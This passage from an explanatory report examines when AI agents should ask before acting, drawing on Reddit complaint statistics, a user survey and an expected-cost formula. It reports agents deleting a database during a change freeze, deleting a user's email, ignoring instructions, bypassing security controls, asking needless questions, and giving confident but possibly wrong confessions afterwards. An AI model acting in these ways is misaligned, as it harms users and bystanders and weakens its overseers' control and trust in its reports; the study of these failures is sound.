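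After such incidents, users often demand an explanation, and the agent may produce what looks like a confession. The PocketOS agent, for example, admitted that it had guessed. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a founder's database and reported that it had done so without permission during a freeze on changes.

The model generates these confessions as it does any other output, from the conversation so far, which by then includes the deletion and usually the user's accusation. Some of their claims can be checked, such as whether there was a freeze. But "I guessed" is a claim about how the model produced an earlier output, and the model can write that without reliable access to the cause, so the explanation can be fluent and wrong. Better evidence would come from logs of exactly what the model had received before the deletion, or from rerunning it from that point with one change,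 such as restoring the missing instruction.

### Complaints about asking too little and too much

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. Those most relevant to authorization were:

| What users said the agent did | Share of reported failures |
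|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

Complaints that agents asked too few questions outnumbered complaints that they asked too many by more than three to one (276 reports against 81). The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents failed to ask in 4.2% of tasks. People are also more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question.

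The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, most of them in software or research. Each read descriptions of five of the 23 types of failure, so only 14 to 17 people rated each type. They considered unnecessary questions a minor problem, rating their severity 1.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.2 for bypassing security controls. Across all the types, people expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. Acting without asking was among the types they rated as both serious and hard to notice.

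Users notice unnecessary questions but may never discover that an agent should have asked one, so a company that adjusts its agents according to complaints could make them ask too little. The Reddit reports don't show this happening, since more of them complained about missing questions than about unnecessary ones, but they include only the cases that somebody discovered.

### How much initiative should an agent take?

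Askell and Carlsmith defend initiative, arguing that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and that excessive caution carries real risks. People delegate work to save time, and an agent that asks about every detail leaves them with much of the work. It may also ask about things they don't know. Some unrequested actions are also welcome. In Yan's experiment, most people who saw every prompt approved a call to confirm a flight.

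A simple calculation shows when a question is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that the action is not what the user wants, q the chance that asking would prevent the mistake, L the cost of the mistake, and c the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if:

p × q × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to delete branches from a server, with a 2% chance of being wrong. A mistake would take five hours to repair, and the user would catch it half the time if asked. Asking first would save an average of three minutes (0.02 × 0.5 × 300 minutes), which justifies a one-minute interruption. With the same odds, asking before renaming a file would save only three seconds if the user could restore the name in five minutes.

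The calculation favours taking initiative when an action can be reversed, but it relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that has seen no sign of a second reservation for Sophia Silva will put the chance of a mistake near zero, however much harm the mistake would do. Zhao and colleagues' formal standard avoids this problem by requiring the agent to look or ask, however unlikely a mistake seems. An agent may also count only its user's losses, even though a server branch it deletes may belong to a colleague. Wang and colleagues found that some incidents in which the system led the work harmed people who had never used it.

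Approval fatigue complicates the argument for restraint, because a user who receives more questions may consider each one less carefully, which lowers q. Agents can limit this by doing the harmless work first. For example, an agent could find the old branches, check which have been merged, and then ask one question about the 14 it proposes to delete. It also helps to ask before the user leaves for the day, because a job that stops for a question at two in the morning might have to wait for hours.

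OpenAI's October 2026 guidance describes a case in which the agent can make an assumption without asking first. If a user who once mentioned valuing predictable hours wants help comparing job offers, the model may assume they still do, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. This works because the user reads the comparison before choosing a job. If an agent deleted backups on the assumption that the user no longer needed them, disclosing the assumption afterward would be too late.

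In Mittal and colleagues' survey, the most common longer-term remedy described by users who had experienced these failures was changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of the total. When the failure involved too much autonomy, users also restricted what the agent could access or do without asking. In the inbox case, the user had already given the right instruction, but the agent lost it. If the agent had been able to read her email but not delete it, she would not have lost any messages.
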